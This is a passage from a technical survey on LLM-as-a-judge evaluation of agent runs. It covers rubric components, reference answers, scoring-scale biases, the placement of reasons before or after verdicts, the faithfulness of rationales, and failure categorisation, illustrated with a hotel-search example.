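Removing the criteria lowered agreement with people more than removing the reference answer did. Removing both lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 0.179, compared with a total of 0.103 when the drops from removing each one separately are added together. Each part can therefore partly replace the other, probably because a judge can infer some of the criteria from a good answer. Agreement fell further for Llama, the weaker judge, in every case.

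Repeatability hardly changed on this dataset, even when the judges had neither part, although GPT-4o's correlation with people then fell by more than a quarter. A second dataset, EvalBiasBench, contains answers with flaws that tend to mislead judges, and its criteria, written by GPT-4o, penalise those flaws. Removing these criteria lowered alpha slightly, from 0.865 to 0.839 for GPT-4o and from 0.768 to 0.725 for Llama.

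In this study, "criteria" means both the quality to judge and the descriptions of all five levels. The researchers also tested removing only some of the descriptions. Describing just levels 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, and gave the highest correlation with human scores of any version tested. The judges could apparently infer the middle levels from the two ends.

That is plausible when the levels are degrees of one quality, such as how clear an explanation is. It is less likely to work for the hotel scale, whose middle levels rank one kind of flaw above another. A judge that saw only the descriptions of 1 and 4 would again have to guess whether an unsuitable hotel is worse than a missing email. A correlation over thousands of varied responses could stay high even if the judge guessed wrong in such cases.

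### Examination questions with and without the official answer

A newer study, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), found almost the opposite about criteria. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including some that called for short answers, essays, or drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers. The same six configurations then judged every set three times.

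Lin added two check sheets with known marks, one empty and one containing the official answers. The judges gave 3,456 verdicts across all eight sheets. The empty sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

On the model-written answers, 95.6% of the variance in scores came from differences between the answers and only 0.2% from some judges being stricter than others. The remaining 4.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Differences in strictness mattered far more in Sunkavalli's essay study. The more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones.

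Lin then took the 12 questions with the most detailed marking schemes and removed parts of them:

| What the judge received | ICC between judges |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference. When Lin also removed the official answers, agreement fell and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. On a mathematics question and a civics question, where the judges could work out the answer themselves, they separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its original size.

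The result rests on only 12 questions. Three were essays with no official answer, and the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same score whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No person marked any of the answers, so the study can't show which is true, or whether the judges' scores on the other questions match an examiner's.

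### A low ICC without more disagreement

Lin also warns against reading every fall in the ICC as a rise in disagreement. It can also fall because the scores bunch together, as Lin's four groups of questions show:

| Marking scheme | ICC | Average gap between highest and lowest judge | Spread of answers' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an official answer only | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
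| One criterion, two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion, three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

The last two columns are fractions of full marks. Judges disagreed no more on the first group than on the last two, but they gave all the answers in the first group similar scores. If the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.22²/(0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.043 instead, the ICC is only 0.43.

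The same caution applies to the ICC's fall from 0.888 to 0.628. On the questions that had separated the writers well, the typical spread of scores shrank to 68% of its earlier size. If the spread shrank that much on all 12 questions and the judges' errors stayed the same, the ICC would fall only to about 0.79. So the judges probably disagreed more without the official answers, but part of the drop came from the scores bunching together.

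The two-level questions had by far the smallest gaps between judges. This isn't good evidence for pass/fail labels, because Lin considers the agreement largely automatic and the questions were different from those with more levels.

### Why the two studies disagree about criteria

The tasks differ in how much a reference answer covers. An examination question usually makes clear what to judge, and its official answer contains most of what the criteria would check. A BiGGen-Bench response can be good in many ways, so a reference answer is only one example of a good response, and the judge needs criteria to know which of its features matter. The BiGGen-Bench experiment also removed the name of the quality being judged along with the level descriptions, which is a bigger loss than removing a marking scheme from a chemistry question.

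The judges are also about two years apart. Llama depended on the criteria more than GPT-4o did, so newer judges may need them even less.

The choice of measure probably matters too. Lin measured agreement between judges, which can result from shared mistakes, while the earlier study found that agreement with people fell.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, show that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing detectably more with experts. They found the rubric clauses on which five recent judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, alpha between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting randomly chosen other clauses had little effect, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed ones. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewrites produced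 no clear gain in agreement between judges or with experts.

A rubric may also leave out conventions that human raters follow. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave four judges the same level descriptions for seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers. Average weighted kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 among the judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between the judges and the human labels. On six of the seven sets, every judge gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. The human raters had worked from the original instructions, not the researchers' versions, which could explain some of the gap.

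### Agent tasks without a reference answer

Many agent tasks have no reference answer, which was the part of the rubric that mattered most in Lin's study. For the hotel search, even a complete reference list could lead the judge to mark down three other hotels that are just as suitable.

In the examination results, judges managed without the official answer when they could work it out themselves. This suggests supplying only the facts a judge can't work out, instead of a full reference answer. A judge can count the hotels and compare the listed prices with $150, but it can't work out a hotel's cancellation terms. A copy of those terms, saved when the agent ran, would serve as an answer key for that requirement without fixing which hotels the agent must choose. The live reference agent in LiveMCP-101 and the tools in AJ-Bench are other ways to supply missing facts. No experiment described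 here has compared these options on the same runs.

A judge can also write its own reference answer before marking. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges much better at detecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they tended to reject correct work when it was wrong. A judge that did the hotel search first and misread one hotel's terms could therefore fail an agent that had read them properly.

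Judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training. The judges often graded by what they had learned instead, and changing the prompt helped only a little. Ignoring an absurd reference can be sensible, but a judge that did the same with a correct reference would make errors, for example if a hotel had changed its refund policy since the judge was trained.

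### Short examples and long rewrites

Examples inside a criterion take less work to write than a full reference answer. Sharma and colleagues tested them on the research reports in *ResearchRubrics*. Their experts added a few short examples in brackets to each criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. In the hotel task, "all refundable" could become "all refundable (e.g., free cancellation, full refund before arrival)".

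The examples raised macro-F1 with the experts by 1 to 3 points for two-level labels and by 3 to 4 points for three-level labels. In a separate test, a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, and macro-F1 fell by 15 to 22 points:

| Agent whose reports the judge marked | Two levels, experts' criteria | Two levels, machine-expanded | Three levels, experts' criteria | Three levels, machine-expanded |
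|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini | 0.760 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

The loss is far larger than the gain from good examples. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If a model rewrites "all refundable" as "all refundable, with clearly stated deadlines and no administrative fees", a judge that applies the new text correctly will fail some hotels that satisfied the original criterion. Those verdicts would then count as errors when compared with the experts' labels.

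Machine rewriting isn't always harmful. When Han and Kim also had Opus 5.5 rewrite whole rubrics but told it not to add anything new to judge, agreement with people didn't detectably change on any of their three datasets. The different results may come from that instruction, the newer model or the tasks. Longer guidance can also change how strict judges are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt made judges reject more correct answers.

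### Tying marks to quoted evidence

A rubric can also require the judge to quote the part of the work that supports each mark. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built this into a system called RULERS, which has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the system reuses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. A program checks the citation against the text where it can.
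3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa between human scores and those of GPT-4o mini as the judge. The four datasets cover two kinds of student essay, summaries, and sentences written from structured data.

| Method | ASAP 2.0 essays | DREsS essays | Summaries | Sentences from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
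| One direct score | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Direct score, fitted to human scores | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Quoted evidence added between 0.02 and 0.05 on each dataset. The statistical uncertainty is about as large, so the consistent improvement across datasets is more persuasive than any single gain. Fitting the scores to human marks helped even the simplest method, but RULERS still did much better on the essays. Its results also stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reworded the rubric or reversed the order of the criteria.

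In the hotel run, a judge that had to quote each hotel's cancellation terms would be less likely to overlook the words "non-refundable rate". A program could confirm that the quotation appears in the trajectory, but it couldn't easily detect terms quoted for the wrong room, so the judge could still base a wrong mark on a genuine quotation.

### The order and names of the levels

Changes that leave a rubric's meaning intact can still change the marks. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying this after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for judging a financial adviser, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They took a standard prompt that listed levels from 1 to 5 and changed one feature at a time. The table shows how many marks changed on BiGGen-Bench:

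| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

A judge's marks can change without getting worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 after the changes to order and names. The reference answer changed the most marks from GPT-4o, but full-credit references gave some of the best agreement with people. References worth 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges tended to give other answers the same mark as the reference. A developer who shows the judge only one example should therefore choose full-credit work.

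Some of these marks might have changed anyway if the judge had simply read the same prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, allowed for this. They kept the level descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and compared the result with an ordinary repeat. These are three of their seven judges, marking news summaries:

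| Judge | Same mark on an ordinary repeat | Same mark after reversing the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |

Gemma lost about 17 points after the reversal compared with its own repeats, while GPT-5.4 lost only about 4, even though the two look equally robust if only their results after the reversal are compared. Across five datasets, reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 tests. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when they checked facts against the source article and most affected when they judged coherence or relevance. A requirement such as "refundable", which the judge can check against a hotel's terms, may therefore be less prone to this bias than "a good list".

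Averaging the scores from both directions raised the correlation with human scores in 13 of 14 tests, by up to 0.04. The judge has to read each piece of work twice, and some of the gain may come simply from averaging two scores.

Judges can also favour a position in the list of levels. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated five levels so that each mark appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, choosing it 28% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost unbiased.

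Pass/fail labels are also subject to this bias. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine levels, and for five of the six judges the bias was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine. Changing the order of the levels also changed which of several responses ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Li and colleagues advise against listing levels in random order, since a single random order often made judges less accurate. Xu and colleagues averaged marks over several random orders, which cancels much of the bias. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%. Agreement with people improved mainly for strongly biased judges, so a developer can first test a few orders on a small sample and average over several orders only if the marks change.

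## Asking the judge to give its reasons

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation as well as a label. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the usual argument that explanations help people understand and trust a result and also make it more accurate. Later experiments support the claim about accuracy only in some conditions. An explanation can improve a label only if the judge writes it before giving the label.

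### Before the label or after it

A judge can write out reasoning at three points:

| Text | When the judge writes it | Can it change the label? | Can the developer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Before the visible answer begins | Yes | Often only in part |
| Rationale before the label | At the start of the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Rationale after the label | At the end of the answer | No | Yes |

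Each token that a language model writes depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. If the judge writes "the third hotel has a non-refundable rate" before giving its label, that sentence can affect the label. If it writes "pass" first, anything it writes afterward comes too late to change the label. Its explanation may still mention the non-refundable rate, but the program that collects the labels will record a pass.

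In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt and the agent's work, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the label. When the reasons come first, the chance of each label is an average over all the rationales the judge might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a judge fails the hotel run 60% of the time when it answers immediately. When it writes reasons first, it mentions the non-refundable rate in 80% of its rationales. It fails the run 95% of the time if it mentions the rate and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Overall, it fails the run 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of the time, so writing reasons helps. If it mentions the rate in only 30% of its rationales, it fails the run about 43% of the time, and writing reasons makes the judge worse.

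When the label comes first, the judge draws the label $y$ from $P(y \mid x)$ and then the rationale $r$ from $P(r \mid x, y)$, so the rationale can't affect the label. The request for a rationale can still affect it, because the request is part of the prompt.

Reasoning models complicate this because they work through the problem before writing the visible answer. The order of the visible parts should matter less for them, and the visible rationale may leave out much of what they considered. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports a possible example, in which a small web agent was trained on runs by Gemini 3 Pro. Giving Gemini a larger budget for hidden reasoning didn't make its visible reasoning longer, and the agent trained on those runs succeeded on 24.4% of test tasks, compared with 41.5% with the smaller budget. Lù and Reddy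 suspect that Gemini left more of its reasoning out of the visible text.

### Experiments that change the order

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* directly tested the order of reasons and verdict. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. They gave reasons and then a true-or-false verdict, a verdict and then reasons, or only a verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, in eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model.

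Giving the verdict before the reasons was the most accurate format in five of the eight combinations. It made the judges more lenient than giving the reasons first did, so they correctly passed more of the criteria that an answer met but correctly failed fewer of those it didn't meet. Giving only a verdict was the most repeatable format.

Another model then checked whether the judges' reasons supported their verdicts. In seven of the eight combinations, the reasons supported the verdict more often when they came after it. This may not be an advantage, because a judge that wrote whatever justified the verdict it had already given would produce the same result.

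The researchers also trained models on the verdicts. Giving the verdict before the reasons produced the best-scoring model, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the small Qwen judge but only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. Many of the differences were small. In a repeat of the test with a larger model, giving the verdict first scored higher than giving reasons first in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored 0.035 lower in the fourth.

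Reasons written after a verdict can't be why that format did better than a verdict alone, so the cause must be something else, such as the wording of the prompt or chance in training. The correct labels also came from other models rather than people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasons don't always improve a verdict than that they should always come last.

### Asking about success last

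A judge can also answer other questions before giving its verdict. Lù and Reddy used this method to choose which of Gemini's web runs to train on. Their judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, answered four questions about each run:

- whether the agent repeated actions without making progress
- whether it took unnecessary actions with unintended side effects
- how close to optimal its work was, on a four-level scale
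- whether it succeeded

Lù and Reddy put the question about success last so that the judge would consider possible problems before deciding, and they say this reduces confirmation bias. That effect is plausible because the judge's earlier answers are part of the text from which it predicts its verdict. In the hotel task, a question about unmet requirements could draw the judge's attention to the refund terms.

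But their ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, don't vary the order of the questions. They show that the judge as a whole was useful, since training on all the runs instead of only those it passed lowered the agent's success rate from 41.5% to 37.0%. They also show that the judge depended heavily on hints about what a successful result should look like. Without the hints, 21.3% of its verdicts changed, although some might have changed anyway if the judge had been run again.

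Asking about problems first could also do harm if the judge answers those questions badly, as GPT-4o did when it looked for side effects in web-agent runs. A judge that has just reported a side effect that didn't happen may be more likely to fail a good run. A developer could test this by asking the questions in both orders about the same expert-labelled runs and comparing the rates of false passes and false failures.

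### Reasons help most when the rubric is thin

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* compared GPT-4o's scores with and without written reasons, while also removing parts of the rubric. The reasons came before the score, and the correlations use the average of five scores for each response in BiGGen-Bench:

| What the judge received | Correlation with people, score only | Correlation with people, reasons first | Alpha, score only | Alpha, reasons first |
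|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.833 | 0.896 |

Written reasons raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but made almost no difference when it had the full rubric. A likely explanation is that a judge without a standard works one out while writing its reasons. For example, if the prompt only asks how good the hotel list is, the judge can list what the user asked for as part of its reasons. Written reasons have less to add when the rubric already lists those requirements.

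Even so, reasons were a poor substitute for a rubric. The criteria alone, without any written reasons, gave a correlation of 0.641.

Asking for reasons helped more when GPT-4o gave a single score with random sampling turned off. In that setting, when the judge had no criteria or reference answer, giving reasons raised the correlation from 0.378 to 0.466. Averaging five scores apparently provides some of the same benefit. When the rubric is clear, the researchers recommend averaging scores given without reasons, because short answers cost less.

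Written reasons also made the scores more repeatable when the rubric was incomplete. On EvalBiasBench, the dataset of answers with misleading flaws, alpha without a reference answer was 0.647 for scores alone and 0.869 with reasons. The judge seems to have usually applied the same standard, even though writing a different rationale each time gave it more ways to reach a different score.

### What reasons do to a graded scale

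Probability-weighted mean marks lose much of their extra detail when the judge writes its reasons first. Wang and colleagues measured how widely each judge spread its probability over the marks from 1 to 9. The table gives the average standard deviation, converted to marks:

| Judge | Dataset | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.33 | 0.93 |
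| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 0.54 | 0.74 |

After writing a rationale, the judge puts most of its probability on the mark that the rationale supports. This moves the mean mark close to a whole number, so slightly different runs are more likely to tie. Across four judges that scored single answers on RewardBench, leaving out the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean mark but only 1.4 points with the most likely mark. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the mean mark, so most of the improvement came from the three smaller judges.

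The judge's uncertainty hasn't necessarily disappeared. The variance of its marks has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = E[\text{Var}(y \mid r)] + \text{Var}(E[y \mid r])$$

The first term in the sum is the variance that remains after the judge has written a rationale, and the second is the variance between rationales. Suppose six in ten of a judge's rationales focus on the four requirements the hotel run met and lead to a 4, while the other four focus on the non-refundable room and lead to a 3. After writing any one of them, the judge looks almost certain of its score. Nearly all the variance is between rationales, so a developer who reads only one can't see it. Averaging the scores from several independently sampled rationales would bring the mean back to about 3.6.

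The results from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* fit this explanation. With the full rubric, replacing one unsampled score with the average of five sampled ones raised GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments from 0.635 to 0.666 when it gave reasons, and from 0.636 to 0.664 when it didn't.

A pass/fail judge's probability of success has the same problem. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 after the judge writes its reasons, a developer who wants to pass only runs above 0.8 can't adjust the threshold usefully.

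There is little evidence on whether giving reasons affects pass/fail labels and graded scores differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests, dropping the reasons improved the mean scores in 30 of 40 cases, but reasons usually helped when the judge had to name the better of two answers. Without them, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one dataset. This result may not apply to pass/fail labeling, which is also a two-way choice but involves judging a single run instead of comparing two answers.

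*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The graded scores produced fewer ties and led to better-trained models in 10 of 16 comparisons. However, the judges' reasons supported the true-or-false verdicts more often than the graded scores in seven of eight combinations. That makes sense, since a reason like "one hotel is non-refundable" justifies a "false" but doesn't show whether the requirement deserves a 6 or a 7.

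The two prompts in this comparison differed in order as well as in the number of levels, since the usual true-or-false prompt put the reasons first and the graded prompt put the score first. The order is unlikely to explain why the reasons fitted the graded scores less well, because giving the verdict first improved the fit in the other test. It could explain part of the difference in training.

### A correct label for the wrong reason

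A judge could correctly fail the hotel run but give the wrong reason, such as that one hotel costs more than $150. A developer who trusted this explanation would try to fix the agent's price filter. Tests that only compare the judge's labels with experts' labels would count this judgement as a success.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) therefore scores rationales separately. It checks a rationale only when the judge has chosen the better of two answers, and the rationale must identify a specific, substantive difference between them rather than just claim that one is "more accurate".

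Good agreement on scores doesn't guarantee similar reasons. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models score 30 emails by students of Mandarin and measured how similar the models' rationales were to a human examiner's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average similarity was 0.57 when its score matched the examiner's and 0.62 when it was one point off. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 0.60 and 0.61. The sample is small, and the measure compares the general meaning of texts, so it may rate "refundable" and "not refundable" as similar. It also can't show whose reasons were right.

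The best evidence on agents comes from *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), in which people checked both where a judge saw an error and why. The agents worked on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop and on data-analysis tasks that required code. Three judges read the runs one step at a time, seeing only what had happened up to that point. For each step, they wrote their reasoning and a short critique, then decided whether the step contained an error.

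Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed the steps the judges had flagged. They could see the whole run, and they labeled each flag as "spot on", right location but poor reasoning, or "should not have flagged". All three first reviewed the same 15 runs, with an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha). They then split up the remaining runs, with one reviewer per run.

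In total, they checked 1,131 flags from 225 runs. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| Judge | Flagged steps | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge identified the right location in about 88% of cases and the right reason in about 65%. Qwen3's results on one set of customer-service runs were similar. Of all its flags, 87% had the right location and 60% had both the right location and the right reason. When Qwen3 or GPT-OSS at high effort found a real error, its explanation was poor in nearly a third of cases.

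The results also depended on the task. Qwen3's flags were exactly right 63% of the time in customer service but 43% of the time in data analysis, while GPT-OSS at high effort scored 58% and 60%. The data-analysis figures are based on only 44 and 55 flags, respectively.

More hidden reasoning cut GPT-OSS's wrong flags from 187 to 68 here, whereas extra reasoning effort made little or no consistent difference in the tests described earlier. Reasoning may have helped more here because the judges had to check each step against a long policy without knowing what the agent would do next. A judge of the hotel run, for example, might object at the fifth step that the agent hasn't checked the cancellation terms, although the agent does so at the eighth.

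*Counsel* doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed, because nobody reviewed the steps they hadn't flagged. A judge that flagged only the most obvious errors could therefore score very well. Qwen3 must have missed at least 146 errors, since it correctly located 216 and GPT-OSS at high effort correctly located 362.

The reviewers also read each critique before deciding whether it was right, and a convincing critique may have persuaded some of them. People who marked the steps without seeing the critiques might have agreed with fewer of them.

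### Does the reason explain the label?

The reason a judge gives can describe a real error and still not be why it chose its label. A judge might fail the hotel run because the spreadsheet looks untidy, but cite the non-refundable room because that is a more convincing reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by changing information that should have been irrelevant. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by one model. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program, and sometimes swapped the labels.

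The study compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third made the judge write notes with supporting quotations, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict.

When the judges received swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the simple prompt and 76% to 82% under the prompt with criteria. When the prompt asked for evidence first, they changed 5% to 22%. The texts stayed the same, so the labels must have caused most of these changes.

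The labels sometimes affected explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's leaned towards the description that matched the label. The share was 10% or less for each of the other three judges.

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. The padding influenced 48% to 70% of explanations under the prompt with criteria, 30% to 55% under the simple prompt and 15% to 26% under the evidence-first prompt. Naming the criteria therefore didn't reduce the padding's influence. In the printed version of that prompt, the verdict still comes before the explanation, so the judge may have reached its verdict before writing anything about the criteria.

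The study reports no confidence intervals, and its judges are small models. When they gave evidence first, the judges also called 82% to 94% of the matched pairs ties, compared with almost none under the simple prompt, and these ties probably account for much of their stability. Tapwal and colleagues point out that resisting irrelevant labels is necessary for a reliable explanation but doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

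Their results seem to conflict with the medical and scientific test, in which giving reasons first was often worse. But that test measured accuracy and allowed free-form critiques, while theirs measured resistance to misleading labels and required quotations, which make it harder for a judge to invent an error.

An agent's own account of its work could also sway a judge, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments for or against an answer changed both language models' and people's judgments of how plausible it was.

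A developer can check a rationale by changing the fact it cites. If the judge's stated reason for failing the hotel run was that one room was non-refundable, the developer can edit the saved terms to allow free cancellation and run the judge again. If the judge still fails the run, the refund terms weren't the only cause. The developer can also change something irrelevant, such as the agent's name, and see whether the label or the reasons change. Each version needs to be judged several times, because some labels change even when the input stays the same.

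### What a rationale is good for if the label doesn't improve

Even when written reasons don't make a label more accurate, they give people something to check. If the judge writes "fail: the third hotel has a non-refundable rate", an auditor can compare that claim with the hotel's terms, whereas the auditor can't learn anything about the judge's mistakes from "fail" alone. The auditor should read the terms before the judge's argument, so that the argument doesn't sway them. Checking still takes time. The reviewers for *Counsel* spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 on each data-analysis run.

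Reasons also let people dispute a label, for example if the judge has rejected "free cancellation" because the word "refundable" is missing. For close cases, Wang and colleagues suggest generating several rationales, each for a different label. A rationale written after a score of 4 will support that score, even if the judge nearly gave a 3. Seeing the best case for each score would help a person settle the dispute.

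Several disputes of the same kind usually mean that the rubric needs a fix, such as a definition of "refundable". The problem may also be in the task. Pisupati and colleagues found a data-analysis task that required average prices but did not specify how to round them. The benchmark's automatic check rejected an agent's correct figures because the agent had rounded them to two decimal places. A fail with no reason would look like the agent's error, while a reason that mentioned the rounding would show that the task needed a rounding instruction.

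Reviewed rationales can also be useful as examples. In a small experiment, Pisupati and colleagues had a judge check each step of a customer-service agent and ask the agent to try again if something looked wrong. Giving the judge 20 "spot on" critiques as examples produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the agent's results. Poor critiques, or a mixture of good and poor ones, produced no statistically significant improvement. A developer who wants to reuse a judge's reasons therefore needs people to check them, even if the labels are already accurate.

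## Sorting failures into categories

One rationale explains one failure. A developer with hundreds of failed runs also needs to know which failures are common, and can ask the judge to give each one a failure category, which is a named type of error. Suppose two agents each fail 40 of 100 hotel searches:

| Failure category | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed an unsuitable hotel | 30 | 5 |
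| Didn't send the email | 5 | 30 |
| Crashed | 5 | 5 |

Agents A and B look the same under pass/fail scoring. Making each agent check every hotel against the request could prevent up to 30 of A's failures but only five of B's. B needs a fix to how it sends email.

### Category, severity, location and cause

A developer might record more about a failure than its category. Suppose that in the hotel run, the agent opened the third hotel's page at step 6, but its page-reading tool cut off the text before the cancellation terms. At step 7, the agent listed the hotel as refundable anyway.

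| Label | Question | Hotel run |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What kind of error was it? | Unsupported claim |
| Severity | How much harm could it do? | High, because the traveller could lose the price of a room |
| Location | Where did it happen? | Step 7 |
| Cause | Why did it happen? | The tool cut off the terms, and the agent didn't look for them |

A failure's category, severity and cause can vary independently. For example, claiming without evidence that a hotel has a pool is less serious than some other unsupported claims. A developer who knew only a failure's category might rewrite the agent's instructions and never discover that a faulty tool caused it.

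*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent. A developer can change one thing at a time, such as letting a tool return whole pages, and see whether the failure disappears. If the evidence still fits several causes, the guide says the correct verdict is "unresolved".

### Making the categories

People usually develop the categories from the failed runs rather than from a preset list. They read the runs and write free-form notes, such as "listed the hotel without seeing its terms" or "saw 'non-refundable' and listed it anyway". They group similar notes, name and define each group, and then label some of the same runs independently to see whether they agree. Where they disagree, they revise the definitions and try again.

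*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create MAST, a list of 14 failure categories for teams of agents. The study involved six expert annotators, seven agent systems and more than 200 tasks. The categories fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. After three rounds of testing and revising the definitions, Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.88.

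The judge was OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58 without worked examples and 0.77 with them. Other people who use the list may agree less than these annotators did, because the annotators had settled their disagreements together and the written definitions may not convey all of that shared understanding. For example, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines category 2.4 as an agent withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents interpreting the same target differently.

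Definitions also change while people are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In that study, nine practitioners tried a tool for building automatic evaluations. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs helped them work out their criteria. For example, someone labelling hotel runs might accept "free cancellation" as refundable until a run returns a hotel whose free cancellation ended yesterday.

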